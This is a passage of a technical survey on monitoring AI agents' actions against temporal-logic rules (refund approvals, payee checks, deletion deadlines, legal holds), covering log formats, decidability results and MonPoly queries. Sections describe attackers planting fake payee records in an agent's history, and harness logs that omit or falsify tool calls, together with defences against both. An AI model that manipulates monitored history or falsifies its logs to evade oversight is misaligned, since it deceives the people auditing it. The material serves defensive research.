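| Banking | A transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office | Any unapproved sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office | An email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The variable raised the ratio of detection to false alarms from 1.80 to 2.92 in banking and from 2.79 to 3.61 in the office tasks, because it removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the detections. But the improvement amounts to five benign runs in banking and two in the office tasks, all by one model that was more than two years old when the study appeared.

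The researchers also pooled the benign runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The payee rule cleared 75 of 700 banking runs that the generic rule had flagged, and the recipient rule cleared 37 of 1,376 office runs. The very small p-values they report for both changes are less impressive than they look, because each narrower rule can fire only where the generic one does, so false alarms could not have increased. The size of each change is more informative. The false-alarm rate fell by about 11 percentage points in banking, roughly half the gain with GPT-4o, and by less than 3 in the office tasks.

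The payee rule still flags about a quarter of the benign GPT-4o banking runs, because a first payment to a new payee, such as a supplier or landlord, breaks the rule even when the user wants it. The rule could allow new payees that the user has approved, but this again requires the log to record approvals.

### Whether the monitor can trust the history

History that an outsider can write into cannot be trusted. The payee rule is only as good as the event known_payee(p), so the monitor needs a reason to believe it. Kekatos and colleagues propose binding each value to a lookup that the agent itself issued. A payee then counts as known only if the name arrived in the answer to such a lookup. If t identifies the lookup, the condition is:

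`∃t. ONCE (result(t,p) ∧ PREVIOUS lookup(t))`

A payee's name that appears anywhere else in the material the agent reads no longer counts, even if it is formatted like an account record. In the researchers' tests, this change stopped every manipulation of the history they tried, without changing the detections or false alarms in the table above. It does not protect against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup. An evaluation without an attacker would have shown no difference between the two versions of the rule, so a company that tests only on ordinary runs could easily choose the weaker one.

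The company also has to trust its own software. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls, writes the log. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. SWE-agent rejects a reply that contains several calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

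Cryptographic seals can expose later edits to a log, but they don't show whether its entries were true when written. A hash chain, for example, gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entries before it. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, its hash chain passed verification every time. They also compared the harness's log with a second log, kept outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model. This way they found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

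For the example service, the effect of a lost event depends on where the event stands in the rule:

| Rule | Losing this event can hide a violation | Losing this event can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Refund | Approval |
| R2 | Payment | None |
| R3 | Reading or sending | None |
| R4 | Deletion request | Completed deletion |

The company will probably hear about false alarms, because an employee will point out that the approval exists. Nobody complains about a refund that is missing from the log, so an independent record is most useful for the events in the middle column. For R1 and R2, that record could be the payment provider's statement.

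This kind of false alarm arises because MFOTL treats an event missing from the log as one that did not happen. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes this as confusing the absence of a fact with its negation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an email that needed prior approval, where the server's approval log for that hour was lost. The correct verdict is "undecidable", and the lost log should be reported separately as a record-keeping failure. The monitor can report a missing approval as a violation only if the approval log is complete for the relevant period.

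Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, built this third possibility into a checker for first-order temporal rules. Each basic statement is true, false or unknown. The checker settles as much of the rule as it can and returns the rest as a shorter formula, to be checked when more information arrives. They applied it to the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule that govern the sending of patient data. By their estimate, the checker could automatically settle every basic statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the basic statements in another 24. Many of the others depend on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious.

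### A twelve-field log format

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event should have twelve fields. The right-hand column relates them to the rules discussed so far.

| Fields | What they record | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | The windows in R2 and R4 |
| actor, tool, action | Who did what, and with which tool | All rules |
| object, recipient | What the action affects and who receives it | The order in R1, the receiving user in R3 |
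| source, trust_domain | Where a value came from and how far to trust it | The payee rule |
| approval_id | The approval that covers the action | R1 |
| session_id | The session to which the event belongs | Telling an old contact from one added during the session |
| state_before, state_after | The situation before and after the action | Confirming a deletion for R4 |

The three collections contain the tool and the action, and some of the objects and recipients. They lack timestamps, approval and session numbers, states and trust domains. The researchers argue that these fields are easy to add, because the harness has all of them when it calls a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), however, ranks links between values and their origins as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale.

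The list is also incomplete for a service with many users. R2 and R3 need to know which user the agent is acting for, but the list has no separate field for this, so the company would have to derive the user from the session or add a thirteenth field. A spending cap would also need the amount.

An approval number is little use unless the approval records what the person approved. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email. The company's policy required an approval that named the recipient and the attachment, and the complete log of approvals contained none for that email, so the email violated the policy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes an eight-field format that likewise ties each approval to one specific action and records who approved it, when, and what they saw on the screen.

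Common logging standards don't yet cover everything a rule may need. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for agent logs, has identifiers for agents and conversations, but its attributes for creating and invoking agents don't include one for approval. The EU's AI Act is even less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

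A fuller log holds more personal data, which is a reason to remove fields. The company can use Ferrando's condition to check which removals are harmless. R1 and R3 depend only on whether two values are equal, so the company can replace every order number, item label and user name with a code, provided that each value always gets the same code and no two values share one. If it deletes the values or draws a new code for each event, the monitor can no longer match a refund to its approval. To check a spending cap, the monitor needs the real amounts, because it can't add up codes.

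## Choosing a question the monitor can answer

Once the log records everything needed to check a rule, the company has to decide what the monitor should work out from it. A monitor can report a violation after it has happened, or it can warn as soon as a violation has become unavoidable. The warning may come weeks earlier than the report, but for rules with variables no program can give it in every case.

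### A deletion request under a legal hold

R4 gives the service 30 days to carry out a deletion request. Suppose the company adds a rule about legal holds, which oblige it to keep data that may become evidence in a lawsuit. The event hold(q) records that the company's lawyers have placed a hold on the data that deletion request q covers. The hold rule forbids deleting the data after that:

`ALWAYS ∀q. (deleted(q) → ¬ONCE hold(q))`

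Ana submits deletion request 7 on day 0, and the lawyers place a hold on the same data on day 1. The service now has to violate either the hold rule, by deleting the data, or R4, by not deleting it.

| Day | Event | Ordinary monitor | Monitor with early verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ask_deletion(7) | No violation | No violation |
| 1 | hold(7) | No violation | Violation unavoidable |
| 2 to 30 | Nothing about request 7 | No violation | Violation unavoidable |
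| 31 | Any event | R4 violated | R4 violated |

MonPoly behaves like the ordinary monitor in the table because it evaluates R4 for day 0 only when the 30 days are over. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez describe the general problem in *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*. A verdict is sometimes inevitable, but the monitor waits because the verdict "seemingly depends on future inputs". A verdict on day 1 would give the company 29 days to inform Ana and find out which duty takes priority.

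Letting the lawyers release a hold is a small change to the rule that can remove the conflict. The condition on a deletion becomes `¬(¬release(q) SINCE hold(q))`. The company can then still satisfy both rules after day 1, for example with a release on day 20 and a deletion on day 21, so the monitor has nothing to report yet.

Early verdicts add nothing for R1, R2 and R3, because as long as the log contains no violation, the agent can avoid one forever by making no more refunds or payments and sending nothing. Early verdicts matter when one rule requires an action, as R4 does, and another forbids it.

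### The word problem and the prefix problem

Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, separate two computing tasks. In the word problem, a program receives a rule and a finite log and decides whether the log satisfies the rule, as if the run had ended there. In the prefix problem, it decides whether the verdict is already final. To make this precise, let L be the set of infinite runs that satisfy the rule, and let uw be the log u followed by the continuation w:

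- u is a good prefix if uw is in L for every infinite continuation w.
- u is a bad prefix if uw is in L for no infinite continuation w.

Ana's log on day 1 is a bad prefix for R4 and the hold rule taken together. Many logs are neither good nor bad prefixes. For example, a log that satisfies R1 so far isn't a good prefix, because an unapproved refund could still follow.

If a program treats the log as complete, later events can overturn its verdict. A log that ended on day 0 would violate R4 because the service hasn't deleted Ana's data, but a deletion on day 5 would repair the violation. *First-Order Linear Temporal Logic for Testing Distributed Protocols* (Ferreira, Policarpo and colleagues) therefore distinguishes a current violation, which some continuation of the log can repair, from a permanent one, which no continuation can. Ana's case is a current violation on day 0 and a permanent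 one from day 1. A program that solves only the word problem gives the same answer on both days. MonPoly avoids retracting verdicts on R4 only by waiting for the 30 days to pass.

### Early verdicts without variables

For propositional rules, a program can find every early verdict. Let u₀, u₁, …, uₙ describe the events in the log, let A be the rule, and combine them in one formula:

`u₀ ∧ NEXT u₁ ∧ NEXT NEXT u₂ ∧ … ∧ A`

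A run satisfies this formula exactly when it begins with the log and obeys A. The log is therefore a bad prefix exactly when no run satisfies the formula. For propositional temporal logic, a program can test whether a formula is satisfiable using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

The prefix problem is also at least as hard as testing satisfiability. A log with one event is a bad prefix for NEXT A exactly if the rule A is unsatisfiable, so a program that solves the prefix problem can also test satisfiability. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

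A monitor doesn't have to repeat this test at every event. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had already shown how to turn a propositional rule into an automaton that outputs good, bad or undecided after each event, using resources that don't grow with the log. For Ana's request alone, the automaton can report the conflict on day 1, and it needs to track only whether the request, the hold and the deletion have happened and how many days have passed.

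Simpler propositional monitors can still be late to report that a rule cannot be satisfied. Some rewrite the rule after each event to leave only what remains to be satisfied. *Monitoring of data-centric business rules and processes* (Vegliach, 2013) gives the example `NEXT NEXT false`, which no run can satisfy. A rewriting monitor turns it into `NEXT false`, then into `false`, and reports the contradiction only after three events. An automaton built in advance can report it immediately.

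### Early verdicts with variables

Bauer and colleagues then asked the same questions about a first-order temporal logic that they had designed for monitoring Android apps. Its quantifiers range only over values in the current event. One of its rules allows an app to send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts. The log records the messages, and the monitor calls a program to look up each number. The results for the two kinds of logic are very different:

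| Task | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability: can any run satisfy the rule? | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Word problem: does the log satisfy the rule, as if it were complete? | At most proportional to rule length times log length | PSPACE-complete |
| Prefix problem: is the verdict final? | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

Undecidable means that no program can give the correct answer for every input, however much time and memory it has.

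The result on satisfiability follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of ordinary first-order logic has a finite model, that is, a finite set of objects and relations that makes it true. Bauer and colleagues translate each sentence into a rule about a single position in the log. That position has to list every object a in the model, as an entry d(a), and all the relations between the objects. Each "for all x" in the sentence becomes "for all x listed under d". The rule is then satisfiable exactly if the sentence has a finite model, so a program that decided satisfiability for rules would contradict the theorem.

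The word problem remains decidable because the log is finite. A program can evaluate the formula by trying the recorded values for each variable one after another. It needs little memory because it stores only the current choices. The problem is PSPACE-complete, but the difficulty comes from long rules with many quantifiers. For a fixed rule such as R1, the running time is polynomial in the length of the log, provided that any built-in tests are fast.

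The proof for the prefix problem uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with a finite set of tiles, each with one word on top and one below. A solution is a sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, whose top words joined together spell the same string as the bottom words. For example, if the three tiles are aa over baa, abb over aab, and aba over ab, then the third, second and first tiles, in that order, spell abaabbaa on both rows. A program can easily check a proposed solution, but no program can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

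Suppose a rule requires the next event to submit a solution for a given set of tiles. The monitor can test any string the agent submits. But before the agent submits anything, a violation is unavoidable if and only if the tiles have no solution. A program that solved the prefix problem for all such rules would therefore solve Post's problem, which no program can do.

This proof relies on a special test for solutions, which ordinary rules about refunds and approvals don't contain. Omer and Peled show in *Runtime Verification Prediction for Traces with Data* that the difficulty remains without it. In their proof, the log contains the string, one letter at a time, with marker events showing where each top and bottom word begins and ends. A formula that refers only to past events can check whether the words match the tiles. So no program can decide, for every first-order rule about the past,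 whether some continuation of the log would violate it.

Researchers on databases had met the same obstacle earlier. Chomicki and Niwiński (1995), in *On the feasibility of checking temporal integrity constraints*, show that a single quantifier inside a temporal operator is enough to make checking undecidable. If all quantifiers are universal and stand outside the temporal operators, checking takes exponential time. R1 has this form if its quantifier moves to the front, which doesn't change its meaning:

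`∀o. ALWAYS (refund(o) → ONCE approve(o))`

The same step works for R3, R5 and the hold rule. It doesn't work for the stricter payee rule, which allows a transfer only if there is some lookup t that returned the payee. That "there is" has to stay inside ALWAYS, because different transfers may rely on different lookups. The payee rule still causes no difficulty, since the agent can always satisfy it by making no more transfers. The class of rules is undecidable as a whole, but many rules in it are easy to decide.

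### A monitor that gives some early verdicts

A monitor can still give correct early verdicts if its users accept that it will miss some. Bauer and colleagues built such a monitor and proved that whenever it reports a good or bad prefix, the report is correct. Its main automaton treats each quantified part of the rule as a yes-or-no fact and starts a separate submonitor for each data value that the part applies to.

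The separation into submonitors also means that the monitor can miss conflicts between rules, including the kind in the example. Suppose R4 has no deadline and the hold rule is written as "after a hold on q, never delete q". Ana's request starts a submonitor that waits for the deletion of item 7, and the hold starts another that forbids the same deletion. Each part can be satisfied by some continuation, so neither submonitor ever reports a violation, even though no continuation satisfies both.

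### Restrictions that make the question decidable

The company can restrict the form of its rules instead of accepting missed verdicts. Logicians have found several classes of first-order temporal rules for which satisfiability is decidable. The table leaves out time windows, which most of these results don't cover, so R4 has the same form as R5.

| Restriction | Rules that fit | What the company gives up |
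|---|---|---|
| Universal quantifiers only, all at the front | R1, R3, R4, R5 | "There is" inside a temporal operator |
| One free variable in each temporal operator | R1, R4, R5 | Remembering pairs of values, as in R3 |
| Two variables for positions in the log | R1, R4, R5 | Events with several values, and most uses of SINCE |
| One register and future operators, on finite logs | R4, R5 | Looking back, as in R1 |
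| A fixed list of data variables, without quantifiers | None of the five | Rules about every order or every user |

**One free variable.** A variable is free in part of a formula if its quantifier is outside that part. `ONCE approve(o)` in R1 has one free variable, and `ONCE read(u,x)` in R3 has two. Logicians call a formula monodic if every temporal operator applies to a part with at most one free variable. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev showed in 2000 that many classes of monodic formulas are decidable. The part of the formula without temporal operators must also belong to a decidable class, and adding equality or functions can make the class undecidable.

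A small change sometimes makes a rule monodic. The stricter payee rule contains `∃t. ONCE (result(t,p) ∧ PREVIOUS lookup(t))`, where both t and p are free inside ONCE. Moving the quantifier inward gives `ONCE ∃t. (result(t,p) ∧ PREVIOUS lookup(t))`, which means the same but leaves only p free inside ONCE. The PREVIOUS part is also allowed, because t is the only free variable inside it.

A second free variable can make the logic undecidable because it lets a rule fix an arrangement of values for the whole run. For example, a rule can require that if y is next to x now, y is also next to x at the following position in the log. The values then work like the cells of a tape, and each position in the log can hold one step of a computation on that tape. The rule can therefore describe a Turing machine, and no program can decide in general whether a Turing machine ever stops. This construction needs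 only two variables, so limiting rules to two variables isn't enough to make first-order temporal logic decidable.

**Two positions.** Limiting rules to two variables is enough for decidability in a simpler setting, where each event has one name and one data value and rules can only compare data values for equality. Logicians call such logs data words. The variables stand for positions in the log instead of users or orders, so R1 becomes "for every refund at x, there is an approval at an earlier y with the same value". A rule with SINCE usually needs a third variable because it has to rule out an event, such as a revocation, at any position between the other two.

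**One register.** A formula can also store a value from the current event in a register and compare it with later values. R5 needs one register to store a complaint's number and check for a later answer with the same number. On finite logs, satisfiability is decidable for formulas with one register and only future operators, but the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Adding a second register or a past operator, or allowing infinite logs, makes the problem undecidable.

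**A fixed list of variables.** Rules that compare numbers need a different approach. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a concert ticket. The agent receives one offer at a time and must always keep the cheapest suitable ticket so far bookmarked. Suppose its user also requires it to end up with ticket 123, which costs €100. Once the agent has bookmarked a ticket for €95, it can never return to ticket 123 without breaking the first requirement. An ordinary monitor would find the violation only at the end of the run, but a monitor could report it as soon as the cheaper ticket appears.

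Gianola and colleagues compute such verdicts by combining an automaton that tracks the order of events with a solver that handles prices and other data. Their rules have no quantifiers and refer to a fixed list of variables, here the current offer and the bookmark. The problem is still undecidable in general, because even simple arithmetic on values from different times can make it so. The researchers identify decidable classes that combine linear arithmetic with lookups in a read-only database, and they have built a prototype. This approach suits an agent with one shopping task better than a service that has to follow every order from 100,000 users.

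### A deadline for answering complaints

Restricting variables doesn't help with R5, because the problem arises even with a single complaint. R5 has no bad prefixes, because an answer may still come. It has no good prefixes either, because a later complaint may go unanswered. A monitor therefore can't determine from any finite log whether R5 holds.

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, use almost the same example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", and give a test based on the form of the rule. It applies to metric temporal logic without data variables, so the complaint number has to be fixed. A monitor can detect every violation of a rule if each UNTIL without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. EVENTUALLY counts as a form of UNTIL. R5 for one complaint, with ALWAYS and → written out, is:

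`¬EVENTUALLY (complain ∧ ¬EVENTUALLY answer)`

The outer EVENTUALLY stands under one negation, which is odd, but the inner one stands under two, so R5 fails the test. With a time limit on the inner operator, only the outer one counts and the rule passes. The company could therefore replace R5 with a rule that allows 14 days for an answer:

`ALWAYS ∀k. (complain(k) → EVENTUALLY[0,14d] answer(k))`

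As with R4, the monitor reports a missed deadline at the first event after it. A busy service will produce that event almost immediately, but a quiet one should add regular clock events to the log so that the monitor can detect that the deadline has passed.

The deadline makes the rule stricter, because an answer on day 15 satisfies R5 but violates the new version. If the company doesn't want to treat late answers as violations, it can keep R5 as a written aim and have the monitor list every open complaint that is at least 14 days old:

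`ONCE[14d,∞) complain(k) ∧ ¬ONCE answer(k)`

### How much undecidability matters in practice

Companies monitor first-order rules every day, and these proofs, which rely on artificial rules about puzzles and Turing machines, don't rule out detecting violations. The word problem is decidable, and a monitor can report every violation of R1 to R4 as long as the rule author writes the formulas so that each check has a finite answer. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about checking finished logs, where the variables only have to range over recorded values.

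Early warning also can't be guaranteed, and neither can an automatic check that a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some run satisfies all of them. The two are closely connected, because a monitor that gave every verdict as early as possible would report an inconsistent set of rules before the first event. More computing time doesn't always help. In ordinary first-order logic, a program that searches long enough will eventually detect any inconsistent set of rules. Ferreira and colleagues note that even this is impossible in full first-order temporal logic, because no program can list all its valid formulas.

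Consistency is also a weaker condition than the company needs. R4 and the hold rule are consistent, because a run without any deletion requests satisfies both. To find the conflict, someone has to add a scenario to the rules, such as `ask_deletion(7) ∧ NEXT hold(7)`, and check whether any run satisfies the combination. Only request 7 matters here, so the formula needs no variables, and if each step stands for a day, the 30-day window can also be written as a finite formula. A program can then prove the conflict before the service starts. This works well for conflicts that somebody suspects, but people have to choose the scenarios.

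A person can sometimes rule out all conflicts at once by describing a fallback, which is a way for the agent to satisfy every rule from any point at which it has not yet broken one. For R1 to R5, the agent can stop making refunds and payments, send nothing that it has read from users' files, carry out every pending deletion and answer every complaint. These five rules therefore always leave it a way to comply. The argument fails when the hold rule is added, because a hold may forbid some of the deletions, and this failed step identifies the conflict with R4.

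As a compromise, Omer and Peled propose that a run-time monitor look only a fixed number of events ahead. With 100,000 orders and two kinds of event, refunds and approvals, there are 200,000 possible next events and 8 × 10¹⁵ sequences of three. Their algorithm avoids trying them all by grouping values that the monitor treats alike. For R1, it has to distinguish only approved orders, unapproved orders and the order in the latest event, which leaves at most six representative events per step, or 216 sequences. This can show that a violation is possible within three events, but it doesn't help with Ana's request, because at 5 million events a day, the deadline is about 145 million events away on day 1.

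For a conflict that the company already knows about, an ordinary rule about the past is enough. The following formula finds deletion requests from the last 30 days that are still open and subject to a hold:

`ONCE[0,30d] ask_deletion(q) ∧ ONCE hold(q) ∧ ¬ONCE deleted(q)`

It reports request 7 on day 1 without any reasoning about the future. If the lawyers decide that holds take priority, the company can also change R4 so that a hold releases the service from the deadline:

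`ALWAYS ∀q. (ask_deletion(q) → EVENTUALLY[0,30d] (deleted(q) ∨ hold(q)))`

The fallback then works again, with one change: the agent carries out only those pending deletions that no hold forbids.

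## Writing the rule so that every check has a finite answer

The query for open deletion requests under a hold can only report requests that somebody has made, so its answer is always a finite list. Other formulas look just as harmless but have infinitely many answers, and a monitor that keeps its results in tables can't evaluate them. Someone who wants to find payees that the agent has never seen before might write:

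`¬ONCE known_payee(p)`

This is true of every string outside the transaction history, including strings that nobody has ever used as an account number. Kekatos and colleagues searched for something slightly different:

`transfer(p) ∧ ¬ONCE known_payee(p)`

This query returns only the payees of current transfers. If each position in the log holds one event, the query has at most one answer per position.

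### Domain independence

The domain is the set of values a variable can take, such as all strings. A formula is domain independent if its answers depend only on the recorded events and the constants in the formula, so a larger or smaller domain gives the same answers. The query about transfers is domain independent, but `¬ONCE known_payee(p)` is not, because each string added to the domain is another answer. Basin and colleagues extended the definition to MFOTL formulas with bounded future operators and proved that a domain-independent formula has finitely many answers at every position.

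*Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries* (Raszyk, Basin and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs from 1969 and 1981 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is domain independent. One way to show this uses the formula `S ∧ ¬r(x)`, where S is a statement whose quantifiers range only over recorded values and r is an event name that does not occur in S. If no events can make S true, the formula never has answers, so it is domain independent. If some events make S true, every x without an event r(x) is an answer, so the answers depend on the domain. A program that recognised domain independence could therefore decide whether S can ever be true, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out.

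### The safe-range test

Monitors use a stricter test that a program can run on the formula's syntax. It checks that every variable can take only values that come from an event or a constant. A formula that passes is called safe-range, and every safe-range formula is domain independent. *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) also states that every domain-independent first-order formula without free variables has a safe-range equivalent. So if the test rejects such a formula, an equivalent one will pass.

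| Part of the formula | Variables it ties down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event | All its variables | `read(u,x)` ties down u and x |
| Variable = constant | That variable | `v = 28` ties down v |
| Comparison of two variables | None | `u = v` |
| A ∧ B | Those that A or B ties down | `send(v,x) ∧ ONCE read(u,x)` ties down u, v and x |
| A ∨ B | Those that both A and B tie down | `refund(o) ∨ delete(f)` ties down neither o nor f |
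| ¬A | None | `¬ONCE approve(o)` |
| ∃x. A | Those that A ties down, except x | `∃m. approve(m,o)` ties down o |
| ONCE A, EVENTUALLY A, PREVIOUS A, NEXT A | Those that A ties down | `ONCE approve(o)` ties down o |
| A SINCE B, A UNTIL B | Those that B ties down | `¬revoke(u) SINCE permit(u)` ties down u |

A formula is safe-range if it ties down all its free variables and if, for every ∃x. A in it, A ties down x.

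Negations and comparisons are allowed as long as another part of the rule supplies the values. For example, Kekatos and colleagues' rule for a building agent detects thermostat settings above 28 degrees outside maintenance periods. The condition v > 28 has infinitely many answers by itself, but the event setpoint(z,v) limits v to the values that appear in those events.

Only B can keep the set of answers to `A SINCE B` finite, because if B has just happened, the formula is true whether or not A holds. When Ana logs in, `open(u,f) SINCE login(u)` is true for Ana and every conceivable file f.

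Both sides of ∨ must have the same variables. Kekatos and colleagues were able to join five kinds of risky action in a single query on the STAC recordings because all five events have the same variable, the number of the attack chain.

### From a rule to a violation query

To prepare a rule for the monitor, the rule's author drops the outer ALWAYS and ∀, negates the rest and pushes the negation inward. For each variable, the author then looks for an event that limits it to finitely many values.

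| Step | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ALWAYS and ∀ | `refund(o) → ONCE approve(o)` | `(send(v,x) ∧ ONCE read(u,x)) → u = v` |
| Negate | `¬(refund(o) → ONCE approve(o))` | `¬((send(v,x) ∧ ONCE read(u,x)) → u = v)` |
| Push the negation inward | `refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o)` | `send(v,x) ∧ ONCE read(u,x) ∧ ¬(u = v)` |
| Tie down each variable | refund for o | send for v and x, read for u |

If the agent reads item 12 from Ana's files and sends it to Ben, the R3 query returns Ana, Ben and item 12.

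The negation in R1 must stay in front of ONCE. "Not once approved" means the same as "at every position so far, not approved", but the second wording contains ¬approve(o) as a separate part, which is true of every order number except the one being approved. MonPoly therefore rewrites "always in the past" as ¬ONCE ¬ before it checks a formula.

An author who forgets to negate the rule will usually get an error message. Basin and colleagues show this with their cap on withdrawals. A user paired with any sum other than their actual total satisfies the cap, so infinitely many pairs satisfy it. MonPoly's `-check` option therefore rejects the formula and prints the part responsible, along with an explanation of where a negation with free variables may appear. Kekatos and colleagues ran all their queries through the same option, and all passed.

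Suppose the company now wants approvals to record the manager m who gave them. A natural first attempt at the R1 query is:

`refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(m,o)`

The variable o is fine, but nothing ties down m. For an unapproved refund on order 18, every conceivable manager is an answer. The formula would also be wrong if the monitor could evaluate it. If Maria approved order 17, the refund on that order still matches with every manager except Maria. The repair is to put a quantifier for the manager inside the negation:

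`refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE ∃m. approve(m,o)`

Now approve limits m to finitely many values within its quantifier, and o is the only free variable. Basin and colleagues make the same repair to a rule about published reports and note that MonPoly can't find it automatically. An equivalence-preserving rewriting could not produce the repair, because the two formulas mean different things. The first attempt comes from a rule that requires approval from every manager, and the repaired query comes from a rule that requires approval from at least one.

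### Infinite answers inside a finite query

A query can have a finite answer and still contain a part with an infinite one. This matters because MonPoly evaluates a formula from the inside out and stores the result of each part in a table. Suppose the agent may pay a new payee only after a waiting period of 24 hours. The company could look for transfers to payees who were still unknown at some point in the last 24 hours:

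`transfer(p) ∧ ONCE[0,24h] ¬ONCE known_payee(p)`

The transfer ties down p in the query as a whole, but not in the part that begins with ONCE[0,24h], which is true of almost every string. Basin and colleagues give rewriting rules that copy the missing condition into such a part:

`transfer(p) ∧ ONCE[0,24h] (¬ONCE known_payee(p) ∧ EVENTUALLY[0,24h] transfer(p))`

The outer ONCE looks back at most 24 hours from the transfer, so the transfer is at most 24 hours ahead of any position the ONCE reaches. The added condition therefore removes no answers from the query, and it leaves only finitely many candidates for p. But the query now depends on future events, so the monitor may take another 24 hours to check a transfer that it could have checked immediately. If the ONCE had no time limit, the new EVENTUALLY wouldn't have one either, and MonPoly would reject the result.

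It is better to ask directly whether the payee was known at least 24 hours ago:

`transfer(p) ∧ ¬ONCE[24h,∞) known_payee(p)`

On a busy log this finds practically the same transfers, without the delay.

A query rewritten by hand may no longer match the rule, so it needs testing. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) compares rules written in both Python and MFOTL, and reports no differences in the violations found at any position in 400 generated logs. Kekatos and colleagues generated 1,400 labelled logs for seven rules, including cases just inside and just outside each time window, and MonPoly classified all of them correctly. They then altered logs in ways with a predictable effect, such as changing an identifier or inserting an irrelevant event, and got the expected verdict in all 780 tests. Tests like these would have exposed the mistake about Maria, but they don't show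 whether a rule catches real attacks.

### Time limits on future operators

R4 becomes the following query, in which ask_deletion ties down q:

`ask_deletion(q) ∧ ¬EVENTUALLY[0,30d] deleted(q)`

The monitor settles each request once the log passes the end of that request's 30-day window, which always happens because MFOTL assumes that time keeps advancing. Amara and colleagues use the same reasoning for rules without data variables, which can be decided once the window has ended. They note that a rule about the next event needs no window, because that event decides it. MFOTL monitors also accept NEXT without a time limit.

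The query for R5 is `complain(k) ∧ ¬EVENTUALLY answer(k)`. It passes the safe-range test, but the monitor could wait forever for an answer to complaint k. MonPoly therefore requires an upper time limit on every EVENTUALLY and UNTIL, so R5 needs a deadline such as the 14-day one. For rules without variables, *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) describes a monitor that accepts operators with no upper time limit, as long as the parts inside them have bounded windows. That monitor wouldn't help with R5 without a deadline, because no finite log can show that the rule was violated.

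Some rules with an unlimited future operator only need turning round. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* contains the rule that after a person's data has been erased, the agent never mentions that person again:

`ALWAYS (erasure(s) → ALWAYS ¬mentions(s))`

The inner ALWAYS looks ahead without a limit, but the rule is equivalent to one that looks back from each mention. Its violation query is then `mentions(s) ∧ ONCE erasure(s)`, which the monitor can answer immediately.

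Time limits also affect how rules should be grouped. Nested windows add up, so a 14-day window that contains a 7-day window can delay a verdict by 21 days. The monitor of Basin and colleagues evaluates a formula at a position only when the results for all its temporal parts are ready. The company should monitor R1 and R4 separately. If it combined them in one formula, the violation query would join a part about orders and a part about deletion requests with ∨, so it would fail the safe-range test. Adding ∃o and ∃q would make the query pass, but the monitor would report an unapproved refund a month late and without identifying the order.

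For stored logs, Basin and colleagues suggest replacing an unlimited window with one longer than the whole log. They warn that the new formula is generally not equivalent to the original and that the output may come only at the end. By default, MonPoly adds a final position with the largest possible timestamp, as if nothing happened after the log ended. If a user asks for a deletion on 1 March and the log ends on 10 March, MonPoly reports a violation of R4 even though the service still has 21 days left. The option `-nonewlastts` stops MonPoly from adding this position.

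### Automata instead of tables

An infinite set can have a finite description. Basin and colleagues' original algorithm can represent the answers to each part of a formula with a finite automaton, which reads a value letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. If the known payees are A1 and B2, a small automaton accepts only these two strings. Swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives an automaton that accepts every other string, and so represents the infinite set of payees never seen before. For pairs of values, the automaton reads both strings in parallel, with the shorter one padded.

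Relations that automata can describe in this way form automatic structures. Negating such a relation, combining two of them or adding a quantifier yields another relation that an automaton can describe, so a rule can use ¬, ∃ and ∀ without restriction. The first version of the waiting-period query would work. Future operators still need time limits, because using automata doesn't shorten the wait for future events.

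Automata add a performance overhead that Basin and colleagues call "significant", and their size is hard to predict. MonPoly uses finite tables instead. Basin and colleagues proved that, under a condition on timestamps, these tables grow at most polynomially with the number of different data values in the log. They left open whether a similar bound holds for automata. Decision diagrams, which DejaVu uses, are another compact way to represent large sets. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* describes DejaVu's performance as "incomparable to MonPoly's".

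Most agent rules gain little from this freedom. Nobody can investigate an infinite list of payees, and every violation of R1 to R4 involves a particular refund, payment, message or request, so a safe-range query exists for each of these rules.

### Translating any query into two safe ones

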